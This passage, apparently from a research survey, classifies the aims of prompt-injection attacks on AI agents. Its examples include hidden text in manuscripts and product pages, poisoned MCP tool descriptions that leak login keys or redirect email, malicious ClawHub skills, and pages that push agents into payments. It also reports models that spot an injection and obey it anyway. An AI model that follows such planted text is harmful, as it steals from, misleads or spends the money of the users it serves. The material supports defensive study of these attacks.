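That conclusion needs a qualification for authors who want their own papers accepted. The models had accepted most of the manuscripts at the start, so 643 of the 720 hidden sentences asked for rejection and only 77 asked for acceptance. According to the study's detailed results, 58 of these 77 (75 per cent) succeeded without a warning, and 31 (40 per cent) succeeded with one. The numbers are small and vary a lot between models. For Claude Opus 4, the successes dropped from 15 to 3 out of 32.

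A model can also point out the hidden text and still follow it. With the warning in place, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the hidden sentence in 61.1 per cent of manuscripts but changed its recommendation in 99.4 per cent. A reviewer who reads the model's whole reply might at least notice its remark about the sentence.

Newer models are still vulnerable to instructions hidden in papers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences. Because LLM reviewers tend to score generously, the researchers measured the effect only on papers that a model had rated below 8 out of 10. A simple hidden instruction raised a substantial fraction of these papers to a score that would normally mean acceptance, though the effect varied sharply between model families. An author usually can't know which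 model a reviewer will use, and so can't be sure that the instruction will work.

None of these experiments followed a paper through to an editor's decision. A real paper has several reviewers, and the one who uses a chatbot may disagree with it. The experiments show that authors can often control the chatbot's recommendation, enough to make the attempt worthwhile for a dishonest author, but they don't show that a bad paper has ever been published this way.

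Authors also try this outside science and hiring. Search Engine Journal describes a filing with hidden text in three-point white type that told any AI model to agree with it.

### Sellers and brands

Sellers have the most obvious commercial reason to influence an AI system's judgement. Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat promote a product without disclosing the advertisement. The Guardian later built a fake product page for a camera and asked ChatGPT about it. heise's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search* reports that hidden text on the page made the chatbot assess the camera positively even when the visible reviews were negative.

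The Guardian's page was a test, but Khodayari and colleagues found similar text on real sites. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin describes a banking technology report containing hidden instructions to name one company as the leader in its field. Turrin uploaded the report to four chatbots and asked a question chosen to match those instructions. ChatGPT and SuperGrok named the company, and Gemini named a different one. Claude named the company but warned that the file contained instructions to promote it. This is one commentator's informal test, and the file alone doesn't prove who wrote the instructions.

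Microsoft (2026) found a more lasting method on websites with a button that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a message already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the message contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source, or something similar. An assistant that saves this as a memory may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks an unrelated question.

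Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, where a biased recommendation could do serious harm. All were genuine businesses, including one that sold security products. Many probably used ready-made tools advertised as helping a website "build presence in AI memory".

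These figures include attempts whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its example of an executive who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The attempts are still good evidence of the aim, because respectable companies probably wouldn't plant such messages in so many places unless they wanted the recommendations.

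The company writes the text, but the user unknowingly sends it. This gives the company an unusual advantage because the text arrives with the user's authority, which text on a web page would lack. A filter that checks only downloaded pages would also miss it.

Under the owner-authority rule, a company may call itself the best in the business on its own website, but it may not decide what someone else's assistant remembers. The user clicked, but asked only for a summary. Microsoft adds that the harm can spread beyond the company's own claims, since an assistant that trusts a site may also trust comments strangers leave there.

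Product rankings are harder to judge because sellers are expected to persuade. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes the typical situation, in which a shopper asks for a product, a search system retrieves about ten listings, and an LLM ranks them. The seller can change only its own listing and succeeds if that listing ranks in the top few. Some of the manipulations in the study don't have to contain an instruction, such as made-up customer testimonials or passages that imitate a careful comparison and end by choosing the seller's product.

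The rule separates these from ordinary marketing fairly well. A seller may praise its goods and rewrite its description to suit an LLM, as websites have long done for search engines, but it may not invent customer testimonials. The platform has only the text, though, and usually can't check whether a testimonial is real. *SCI-Defense* therefore aims to avoid demoting honest sellers and to give a reason for every demotion, so that a seller can appeal.

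Sellers can manipulate an LLM's rankings very effectively in the laboratory by editing their own pages. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), researchers edited a business's page, checked where an LLM ranked the business among its competitors, and confirmed 62 trials in which it came first. The edits must account for the change because the competing pages stayed the same, but a live search engine could behave differently. On the open web, competitors can also edit their pages, and if they all do, the ranking will reflect how well each one manipulates the LLM. All these sellers write a fixed text in advance, whereas a seller's agent that bargains with the buyer's agent can adjust its pitch during the exchange.

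### Misfiled in 2023

By the three grades, this aim counts as misfiled in the 2023 classification, which puts the only example of it, undisclosed advertising, under manipulated content. The classification omits job applicants and scientific authors, but like advertisers, they want a favourable judgement of their own material.

Manipulated content is the wrong category because it concerns a user who receives a bad answer. A tester who applied it to a recruitment agent would probably check whether hidden text could make the agent misreport a candidate's experience. That test might well uncover the weakness. But revealing the harm to the other applicant requires checking whether the agent prefers a truthful résumé with a hidden instruction to an equally good one without it, and the category gives the tester no reason to make that comparison.

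This verdict is arguably harsh, because Greshake and colleagues did include automated systems such as spam filters among the possible victims, and a résumé screener is a similar kind of gatekeeper. They had also shown that an injection could survive in an assistant's memory, but they classified this as intrusion, a way for an attacker to keep control of a system. A tester would therefore have checked the memory for an intruder's instructions, not for text planted by a software company that wanted a recommendation.

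Security specialists had little reason to think of a job applicant as an attacker, but a tester who also read OWASP or Liu, Jia and colleagues would have found examples of doctored résumés.

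## Poisoned tool servers and skills

Someone who supplies one of an agent's tools can reach the model before it starts on the user's request, because the model reads the tool's description first. A seller who wants the agent's recommendation has to wait until the agent reads the seller's page.

When an agent connects to a tool server, the server sends a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs. Shaikh and Montaruli explain in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets no limit on the description's length or content. Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, copy the description word for word into the text the model reads.

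Unlike a web page, a tool description is meant to guide the model, which uses it to decide when and how to call the tool. Users seldom read the description, because their software often shows only the tool's name or a simplified summary. The agent loads it again in each new session, so a user who installs a poisoned tool once may be exposed for months. The description can affect a task even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model reads the text either way. The server's operator can therefore influence a task as a participant, when the agent calls the tool, or as a bystander, when it doesn't.

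### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, introduced the name "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). The company's researchers connected Cursor, a popular AI coding program, to a server whose tool appeared only to add two numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description made the agent read the user's private login keys and a settings file that often contains passwords for other services, then send both to the server with the numbers. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the stolen data.

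In a second experiment, a similar number tool from the attacker changed how the agent used a trusted email tool from another server. The agent sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and didn't mention the change. The number tool itself had no part in sending email.

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) described an attack on an agent that could read and send a user's WhatsApp messages. The attacker's server first offered a harmless tool that supplied a fact of the day. After the user approved it, the server replaced the tool's description with a malicious one, which led the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker through WhatsApp. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the agent had legitimate access to the messages. Running the attacker's tool in a sandbox would not have helped either, because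 the agent never called it.

On 9 April, the researchers added a test without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack took more work, perhaps because models give less weight to a tool's output than to its description. Both attacks aimed to get private data from the same app.

### Three problems with one name

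People often use "supply-chain poisoning" to describe injected text in a tool's description, a server that changes after the user has approved it, and ordinary malware packaged as a tool server. The name comes from the older practice of tampering with software components that other people install.

The WhatsApp server changed its text after approval, but an attacker can also change a server's code. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* describes a server that Koi Security, the firm that found it, called the first malicious MCP server in the wild. It connected agents to the email service Postmark and had about 1,500 downloads a week. According to BeyondMachines, it worked as advertised until September 2025, when the attacker added one line of code to send themselves a hidden copy of every email. The attack used no planted text, and the model did its job correctly.

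Invariant Labs recommends that an agent's software accept only a fixed version of each server and check it for changes. Checking only the description would have caught the WhatsApp server but missed a code change like the one to the Postmark server.

Attackers can also take over a legitimate tool. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes a compromise of MemOS, an open-source memory system for agents. The altered packages, one of them a plugin for the agent OpenClaw, installed programs that stole developers' passwords and keys.

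| Problem | What does the harm | Must the model obey planted text? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected description | The agent, through its own tools | Yes | Invariant Labs' number tool |
| Change after approval | New text or new code | Only if the text is what changed | WhatsApp demonstration (text); Postmark server (code) |
| Packaged malware | A program on the user's computer | No | Fake cryptocurrency servers |

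### Stolen cryptocurrency without an injection

It is hard to decide whether the fake cryptocurrency servers should count as prompt injections. The security firm Apiiro reported them in November 2026, and The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) summarises its findings. Two tool servers on GitHub posed as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster, offering to check a trader's volume and the points that count towards token giveaways.

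A user had to download one of the servers and connect an agent such as Claude or Cursor to it. As soon as the agent started the server, the server installed two malicious programs on the user's Windows computer. One steals data. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, the other replaces it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses, so the payment goes to them. In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent had called any tool, so asking the user to approve each tool call would not have stopped it.

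The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February, valued at November prices and after Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets. The total may include thefts from people who never used an agent, because Apiiro linked the same malware to an earlier GitHub campaign. The total isn't an estimate of victims' losses, and Apiiro published no count of victims.

The attackers reached people directly by manipulating GitHub's search results. One of their projects came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried, and 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had interacted with the projects looked like fakes created in batches. The agent only started a program its user had chosen. This wasn't prompt injection, since no text made a model follow the attackers' instructions. The malware entry on the 2023 list doesn't cover it either, because no model persuaded anyone to download the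 programs.

The case belongs in a study of threats to people who use agents, because the popularity of tool servers gave the victims a reason to run an unknown program. But it shouldn't count as evidence that attackers have new aims against models. The same caution applies to any headline figure for "malicious MCP servers", unless the count was based on how each server worked.

### How often a poisoned tool works

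Shaikh and Montaruli measured the problem across 11 agent frameworks and, for comparison, OpenAI's plain API. In each test, an agent received a harmless request and had access to a legitimate tool server, a malicious one, and a folder containing a planted secret. A stand-in for the attacker's server recorded any contact. The researchers ran 45 attack scenarios with 18 models on all 12 set-ups, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

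By their count, 2,113 of the attacks succeeded, or 22.9 per cent of those that produced a result. The stand-in server received the planted secret in only 255 of these cases, or 2.8 per cent of the results. In another 487, it received a request without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the stand-in. Many of those calls went to the malicious server's own tools, so a real attacker could have kept whatever they contained. The rate of actual theft is therefore probably between 2.8 and 22.9 per cent.

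The choice of model mattered most. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon Nova Pro. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

Nine of the 12 set-ups had average attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent, although a single model's rate typically varied by about ten percentage points between set-ups. None of the frameworks deliberately checked tool descriptions. Pydantic AI and AG2 did better by accident. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked the scenarios that imitated a legitimate tool, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls. The worst was smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, and where 34.4 per cent of attacks succeeded.

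Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text or unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only referred to another tool on the same server, which is normal.

The study's results don't predict how likely a particular user is to suffer an attack. The study weights 45 scenarios equally, the scenarios are based largely on published techniques, and similar attacks may have been in some models' training data. It mainly measured attempts to send out data, so it can't show whether attackers who poison tools have other aims.

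### Whose job it is to check

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations in five disclosures, and the organisations rejected all five. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks, replied that its library was supposed to pass on tool information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that an attacker must already control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted. The developers of the MCP software kit said that the application running the agent should review tool calls.

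Microsoft's argument is strong for a server that runs on the user's computer. Such a server has the user's permissions, so its author can steal from the user without involving the model, as happened with the fake cryptocurrency servers. The argument is weaker for a server that runs elsewhere. That server can't open the user's files by itself, so a poisoned description gives its operator access they would not otherwise have.

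Trusting a server also assumes that someone has checked it. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security firm OX found no vetting by marketplaces across 15,465 public MCP servers. Some had expired web addresses, which a stranger might be able to register and take over.

### Malicious skills and ClawHavoc

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that a harmful command in a skill appears among legitimate ones and has the same authority.

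The largest known campaign, ClawHavoc, targeted ClawHub, the public skill registry for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. Koi Security disclosed the campaign on 1 February. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it audited, or about 12 per cent, and later raised the number to 824 as the registry grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

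Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings to appear above the real ones. Their programs collected saved passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* attributes 677 of the skills to one account, while *ASTELD* (2026) attributes 354 to a single attacker. The figures may differ because they come from different stages of the investigation. All of these numbers are counts of listings, not victims, and the download counts can't show how many people installed the skills because the attackers inflated them.

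Broader surveys have found much lower rates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*) collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026. An automated search flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and the researchers ran these in a sealed-off environment with fake passwords as bait. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the full collection, and the registries removed them all. Etteib and colleagues scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces and confirmed 131 as malicious.

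These surveys required strong evidence before calling a skill malicious, so they probably missed some. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each skill for at most 60 seconds at a time, and many of the suspicious skills they couldn't confirm contained code that never activated. Koi, by contrast, audited one registry in the middle of a campaign. Much higher figures usually refer to something other than malicious skills. For example, *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) cites an audit in which 36.8 per cent of ClawHub's skills had at least one security flaw, but a careless author can leave a flaw without meaning harm.

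ClawHub has also grown faster than anyone can check it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that it grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, and that 78 per cent had no stars or comments. Three automated scanners examined 61,990 of the skills and disagreed on 23,702. The scanners caught between 22 and 61 per cent of the skills that human reviewers flagged in a sample. The sample came from only 276 listings whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the percentages may not hold for the whole registry.

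### Whether malicious skills are injections

Reports differ sharply on how many of ClawHub's malicious skills use prompt injection. *SoK: Agentic Skills* puts the share in ClawHavoc at 91 per cent. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found almost no prompt injection.

Both may be describing much the same skills. In the collection that Guo and colleagues studied, 607 skills claim to need another program, which is actually malware. The researchers generally count this as malware delivery, but they also use one such skill to illustrate prompt injection. The right label depends on who follows the instruction. It is prompt injection if the agent installs the program, because planted text has made the agent act against its user, but an ordinary scam if a person does. The same skill can work both ways, so its text alone isn't enough to classify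 it.

Guo and colleagues conclude that most of their collection is familiar supply-chain abuse in a new setting. Their evidence is good but narrow, because they started from skills that others had already reported, and two accounts published 81 per cent of the collection.

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a sharper division. They call 110 of their 157 malicious skills data thieves, which mostly download and run outside code, and 16 agent hijackers, which use written instructions to override the agent's rules. They think the attackers behind the hijackers want control rather than data, but one of their own examples, an email skill, suggests otherwise. It makes the agent send the attacker a hidden copy of messages and keep this from the user. The Postmark server also secretly copied emails to its attacker, but it used a line of code instead of written instructions.

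Most of the aims behind poisoned tools and skills were therefore on the 2023 list, mainly under information gathering. Greshake and colleagues had also anticipated the route with their example of doctored code documentation, and PIAtlas treats tool poisoning as a new channel for familiar techniques. Two aims may be exceptions, because neither is simply theft.

### Getting one's own tool chosen

An agent with several suitable tools has to choose one, and the supplier of the chosen tool may profit. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) treats this choice as something an attacker might want to control. The study describes a search program that compares the user's request with every tool's documentation and keeps the k best matches, from which the model picks one. A supplier's documentation therefore has to get the tool onto this shortlist and then get the model to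 pick it.

Small changes to the wording of a tool's description can make agents use the tool much more often, even though it works no better. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), some edits made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often. The edits that worked included confident claims, usage examples and assurances that someone maintains the tool, according to *Advertising to Agents* (2026).

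The supplier can also be an AI agent. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents sell tools to other AI agents. For each question, the buying agent sees the tools in random order under code names, with descriptions of at most 300 characters that may not mention price, so sellers can compete only through what they say their tools do. The study reports that the selling agents distorted this market spontaneously, which means someone could run a manipulative seller without intending to.

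Under the owner-authority rule, much of this isn't an attack. A supplier may praise its own tool, and a clearer description might help the agent choose well. *Advertising to Agents* cites a survey in which 97.1 per cent of tool descriptions had at least one quality problem, so many suppliers could honestly improve theirs. But a description that orders the agent to use one tool and ignore the others is an injection, because that choice belongs to the user or the developer.

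When a supplier's attempt to get its tool chosen is an attack, the aim is self-interested, like that of a job applicant who instructs an employer's agent to recommend them. The 2023 list misclassifies both attacks for the same reason, since a tool chosen unfairly may still give the right answer.

Being chosen by the agent can also be a step towards another aim. The people behind ClawHavoc and the fake cryptocurrency servers boosted their rankings to get more people to install malware, and their aim was theft. The clearest evidence of suppliers competing simply to be chosen comes from experiments. Real suppliers have an obvious motive, particularly if they charge for each use, but that doesn't show how many have tried it.

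### A lasting place in many agents

The second possible new aim is persistence, which means keeping access to an agent after the first attack. Liu, Chen and colleagues list it as a goal of malicious skills, alongside data theft and hijacking, and so do Etteib and colleagues.

Guo and colleagues found that 12 of their 703 skills target the agent itself instead of the computer it runs on. One changes the agent's settings so that every later session fetches and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again. Another rewrites the agent's stated purpose so that the agent serves someone else. The researchers say these targets have no counterpart in older package malware, which is probably true.

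Persistence isn't new by the standard of the 2023 classification, though. Greshake and colleagues listed it under intrusion and demonstrated it in an assistant's memory. A tester who knew that entry would check whether a compromised agent stayed compromised. They might check the memory and overlook the startup settings, but then they would be missing a route of attack rather than an aim. Persistence is also usually a means to another end, such as theft.

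The reach of these attacks is a better argument that they are new. The worm that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated had to spread from one email assistant to the next, whereas someone who publishes a popular skill or tool server can reach all its users with a single upload. A later update can then change what their agents do, as happened with the Postmark server. This makes the attack far more dangerous, but it doesn't change what the attacker wants from each agent. The 2023 list also included the public at large among its possible victims, so it already covered attacks on many people at once. It gave less coverage to registries, whose operators need to know how many agents a single account could compromise before anyone notices.

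## Agents that can spend money

The gift-card scam that Greshake and colleagues tested on Bing Chat in 2023 could succeed only if the user fell for it. An attacker doesn't need to fool the user when the agent has access to a bank card or a cryptocurrency wallet. If planted text makes the agent pay the attacker, the loss occurs even if the user never reads anything false.

Someone who reads a scam message might notice a strange web address. When an agent pays, the user can catch the scam beforehand only if the software asks for confirmation. Otherwise the first sign is a receipt or a line on a bank statement, and many people would overlook a charge of a few dollars. The bank may also miss it, because the payment comes from the customer's own account in the usual way.

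Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 as a standard for purchases by agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) describes two ways a user can authorize a purchase under AP2. A user who is present approves the finished cart. Since April 2026, a user can also sign a set of limits in advance and leave. The agent then signs each purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against those limits, but nobody asks the user whether it is what they intended.

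Whether the victim gets the money back depends partly on how the agent paid. Customers can usually dispute a card charge, but no bank can cancel a cryptocurrency transfer. AP2 keeps signed records for use in disputes. Aviv and colleagues distinguish a payment without valid authorisation from one where a valid signature covers something the user didn't intend. An injection that misleads the agent before signing produces the second kind, and the signed record could count against a user who asks for a refund.

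### Pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026 the trade press reported two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In the first, attackers used a fake documentation page for a Python library to claim that a $3 licence would fix an error. Text hidden from human visitors presented the payment to agents as a routine step in the task. The page accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and it showed human developers the same false offer. Zscaler traced ten code repositories to the same source, each linked to a similar site.

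SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes Amit Banker, a Zscaler director, who suspects the attackers chose sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. That is plausible, though an attacker would need more than 300 payments of $3 to make $1,000.

To test the page, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No real money was involved. Zscaler calls the results of its two tests "measurable real-world impact", but sandbox tests can't establish that. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount specified on the page, so they probably came from something else.

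The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident monitor entry on the campaign, mentions financial losses, but Zscaler's report documents none.

In April, the security firm Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a collection of live injections. Two of the ten are attempts to get money. One, placed in page code that browsers don't display, instructs agents to pay $5,000 through PayPal and gives the steps for confirming the payment. The other tries to steer agents to a donation link. Sewani argues that the detail in the PayPal text shows it was ready for use in an attack and wasn't just a test. But such detail is easy to write, and some of the other eight look like jokes or self-promotion, including a request for a poem about corn. Sewani reports no victim and no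 payment.

### Money that agents have lost

The best-known loss involves Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a user of the social network X reportedly asked Grok in May 2026 to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to Bankrbot, an automated trading bot. The message ordered a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, and Bankrbot carried it out. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that nobody had stolen the wallet's private key, the secret code that controls it. CryptoSlate couldn't examine the original message because its author had deleted it.

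The tokens were worth about $200,000 according to the database, and $150,000 to $174,000 according to the AI testing company Giskard (2026). The recipient sold them almost immediately. Giskard reports that about 80 per cent of the money came back after holders of the token identified the recipient. A victim without that help would probably have recovered less.

In this unauthorised payment, the attacker wrote to Grok directly instead of leaving text on a page for an agent to find. The tokens came from a wallet associated with Grok, not from a customer's account.

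A larger transfer seems to have had no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) lists a wallet agent's $441,000 transfer among incidents caused by ordinary hazards, in this case a token amount in the wrong unit. CoinDesk probably reported the same incident in February 2026, in an article cited in an updated version of *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025). The CoinDesk headline describes a bot's "tipping blunder" that gave tokens worth about $450,000 to someone who had posted a sad story. If the two incidents are the same, the recipient did want money from the agent, but the size of the gift was the agent's own mistake.

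Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 reports of incidents with agents and found 72 eligible cases of harm outside a test. Sixty-two involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. The researchers also rebuilt incidents offline to see whether models would repeat them. None of five current models repeated the $441,000 transfer or the Grok transfer in the main tests, but an older and much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated both. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes, though by their own statistics a model with no failures in 15 to 30 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 11 to 20 per cent.

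The table sets out what each case shows.

| Case | Text left for agents to find | Did an agent pay? | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake licence pages (Zscaler) | Yes | Only in a sandbox, with 4 of 26 models | None shown |
| Two payment requests (Sewani) | Yes | Not shown | None shown |
| Grok and Bankrbot | No, the attacker wrote to Grok | Yes | $150,000 to $200,000, most of it reportedly returned |
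| $441,000 wallet transfer | None reported | Yes | The whole sum, through the agent's error |

None of these cases shows a web page making an agent give away its user's money. The fake tool servers that diverted cryptocurrency did so through ordinary malware. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against such attacks than it may seem, because someone who lost $3 to a fake licence might never notice and would have little reason to report it.

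### A $31 request becomes $300

A payment example in the MetaPI toolkit shows why the amount alone isn't enough to tell whether an attack took place. A user asks an agent to collect money for a dinner from friends who haven't paid yet. The agent reads the user's note of what each person owes, checks the history in Venmo, a payment app, and sends the requests. Jamie owes $31. Another friend, Stephen, has already paid and included a short message with his payment. In the attack, text in that message makes the agent ask Jamie for $300.

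Wang, Xiang and colleagues count this as an injection. The agent needs Stephen's payment record to know that he has paid, so he is a participant, but controlling his own message gives him no authority over what Jamie owes. The verdict changes if the same $300 comes from someone else's text. The first two rows below follow their analysis, and the last two apply the owner-authority rule to variations on it.

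| Who wrote the text behind the $300 | Relation to the task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen, in the message on his dinner payment | Participant | Injection, because he can't set Jamie's share |
| William, in the message on an unrelated parking payment | Bystander | Injection, because he has no part in the task |
| The restaurant, in a bill from which the agent works out the shares | Participant | Not an injection, though overcharging may be fraud |
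| The user, in their own note | Sets the task | Not an injection, even if the figure is a typing error |

In all four cases the agent sends Jamie the same request. A check on the amount might catch the error, but an investigator would still have to find out which text the agent relied on and who controlled that text.

The example also shows that an attack on a payment need not enrich the attacker. Stephen would gain nothing, because the $300 would go to the user. Jamie would bear the loss, but could prevent it by declining to pay $300 for a $31 dinner. The same message could instead make the agent send Stephen the user's Venmo password, which falls under information gathering on the 2023 list.

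### How often agents pay in tests

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, was an early standard test of this kind and includes a simulated bank. According to *APort Vault* (2026), a later benchmark for payment authorisation, AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. AgentDojo now looks dated. Wang, Xiang and colleagues report that several defences that stopped nearly all attacks on it did much worse in MetaPI, where an attacking model can revise its text up to 12 times.

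In MetaPI, attacks on an undefended agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time in simulated consumer apps, 45.9 per cent in customer service and 44.4 per cent on the command line. Attacks on models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded less often, but still more than 20 per cent of the time in the consumer apps. These figures cover every aim in the benchmark, not only stealing money. An attack counts as successful once the agent requests the harmful action, whether or not the action goes through. *APort Vault* instead measures whether the payment is executed, which matters if a bank or an approval window could block it.

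In MetaPI, the CaMeL defence kept the part of the system that plans separate from the part that reads untrusted text. It stopped every attack in the consumer apps, although technical limits on delivering the attacks to it may have helped. It also cut the agent's score on ordinary tasks from 82.5 to 33.7 per cent. Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, lowered the score only to 80.4 per cent but let a quarter of the attacks through.

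*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) came closer to real conditions by running OpenClaw with real email and chat accounts and a real Solana cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. An unauthorised transfer was one of the attacker's five aims. Across all five, attacks succeeded in from 10.7 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Attacks succeeded far more often through group chats than through email. Zhao and colleagues tried each aim once in a group chat on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and all 15 attempts succeeded with all five models. A stranger in the group could therefore get the agent to send money in every test. Emails succeeded in only 2 to 20 per cent of cases. OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model as if the user had written them, but labelled fetched emails as the output of a tool. OpenClaw's developers can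 fix how it handles group messages, while using a better model would do little to solve the problem.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a test of wallet agents on two Claude models. Both models ignored a false invoice with the attacker's address on it, but both proposed a deposit to a fake service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, and only an outside check on the transaction stopped them. The smaller model also tried to follow two other injections before a safety filter intervened. Most of the attacks failed, but there were only six, and the researchers didn't refine them against the models as MetaPI does. They also told the agents that the network was for research, which may have made the agents more careful.

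A check on the payment itself can stop an attack even when nobody has spotted the injected text. Zhao and colleagues added one to OpenClaw, with rules that blocked risky actions or sent them to a person for approval. With these rules in place, no attack in their benchmark succeeded against the one model they tried. During ordinary work, the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 actions. The rules were written for these attacks, so other attacks could get past them.

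### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

AP2's designers describe preventing prompt injection as "infeasible" in the protocol's security document, quoted in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026). The protocol instead relies on limits in the signed records, such as a price range or a list of permitted merchants, to keep any damage small. But the developers left those limits empty in the sample agent for users who are present.

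*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) reports the first published injection tests on AP2. The agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find outdoor basketball shoes. Instructions in one product's description made the agent rank that product first in all ten trials, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In a separate test, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten trials. Neither test included an attempt to send money to an attacker.

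Louck and colleagues extended this work to three attacks on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use. One got the agent to fetch another user's payment details in 90 per cent of trials, and another got it to build a cart that didn't match the listing in 56 per cent. The third used a single factual claim, for instance about stock, rather than an instruction, and moved the agent from the cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3 per cent of trials. The claim worked on all seventeen Google models they tried, but a model from another company switched products only 1.2 per cent of the time.

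All three attacks leave the signatures valid. Louck and colleagues' own defence blocks the first two by comparing the cart with the listing and the payment request with the user's session. The third creates no inconsistency, so the defence can only ask the user to confirm spending they hadn't authorised. This is much easier if the user states a budget at the start.

The third attack may not be prompt injection in the strict sense, since the model follows no instruction. The seller still has the same self-interested aim as other sellers, which is to get an AI system to choose their product, and here the choice ends in a purchase. A merchant may truthfully say that stock is low, but a false claim of low stock is the same kind of deception as an invented testimonial.

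Agents can also lose money through flaws unrelated to the model's input. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes ways to get a service without paying, or to stop a customer who has paid from receiving it. These are general payment security problems and don't show what attackers aim to achieve with prompt injection.

### Whether money is only a motive

A sceptic could object that money is the motive behind most crime on the 2023 list. People steal passwords to sell them and install malware to empty accounts, and Greshake and colleagues already named financial gain as a reason for an attack. On this view, an agent that can spend money gives thieves a faster way to get it.

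Most thieves are motivated by gain, but a shared motive does not make two aims the same. If it did, stolen passwords and malware would also be a single entry, and the list would be of little use to a tester. Gain is also not always the motive. The attacker makes no profit in OWASP's 2023 example of an assistant that buys things without permission, or from Jamie's $300.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the aim itself. In both the gift-card scam and the fake licence, the injector wants the user's money, which suggests that the aim is old.

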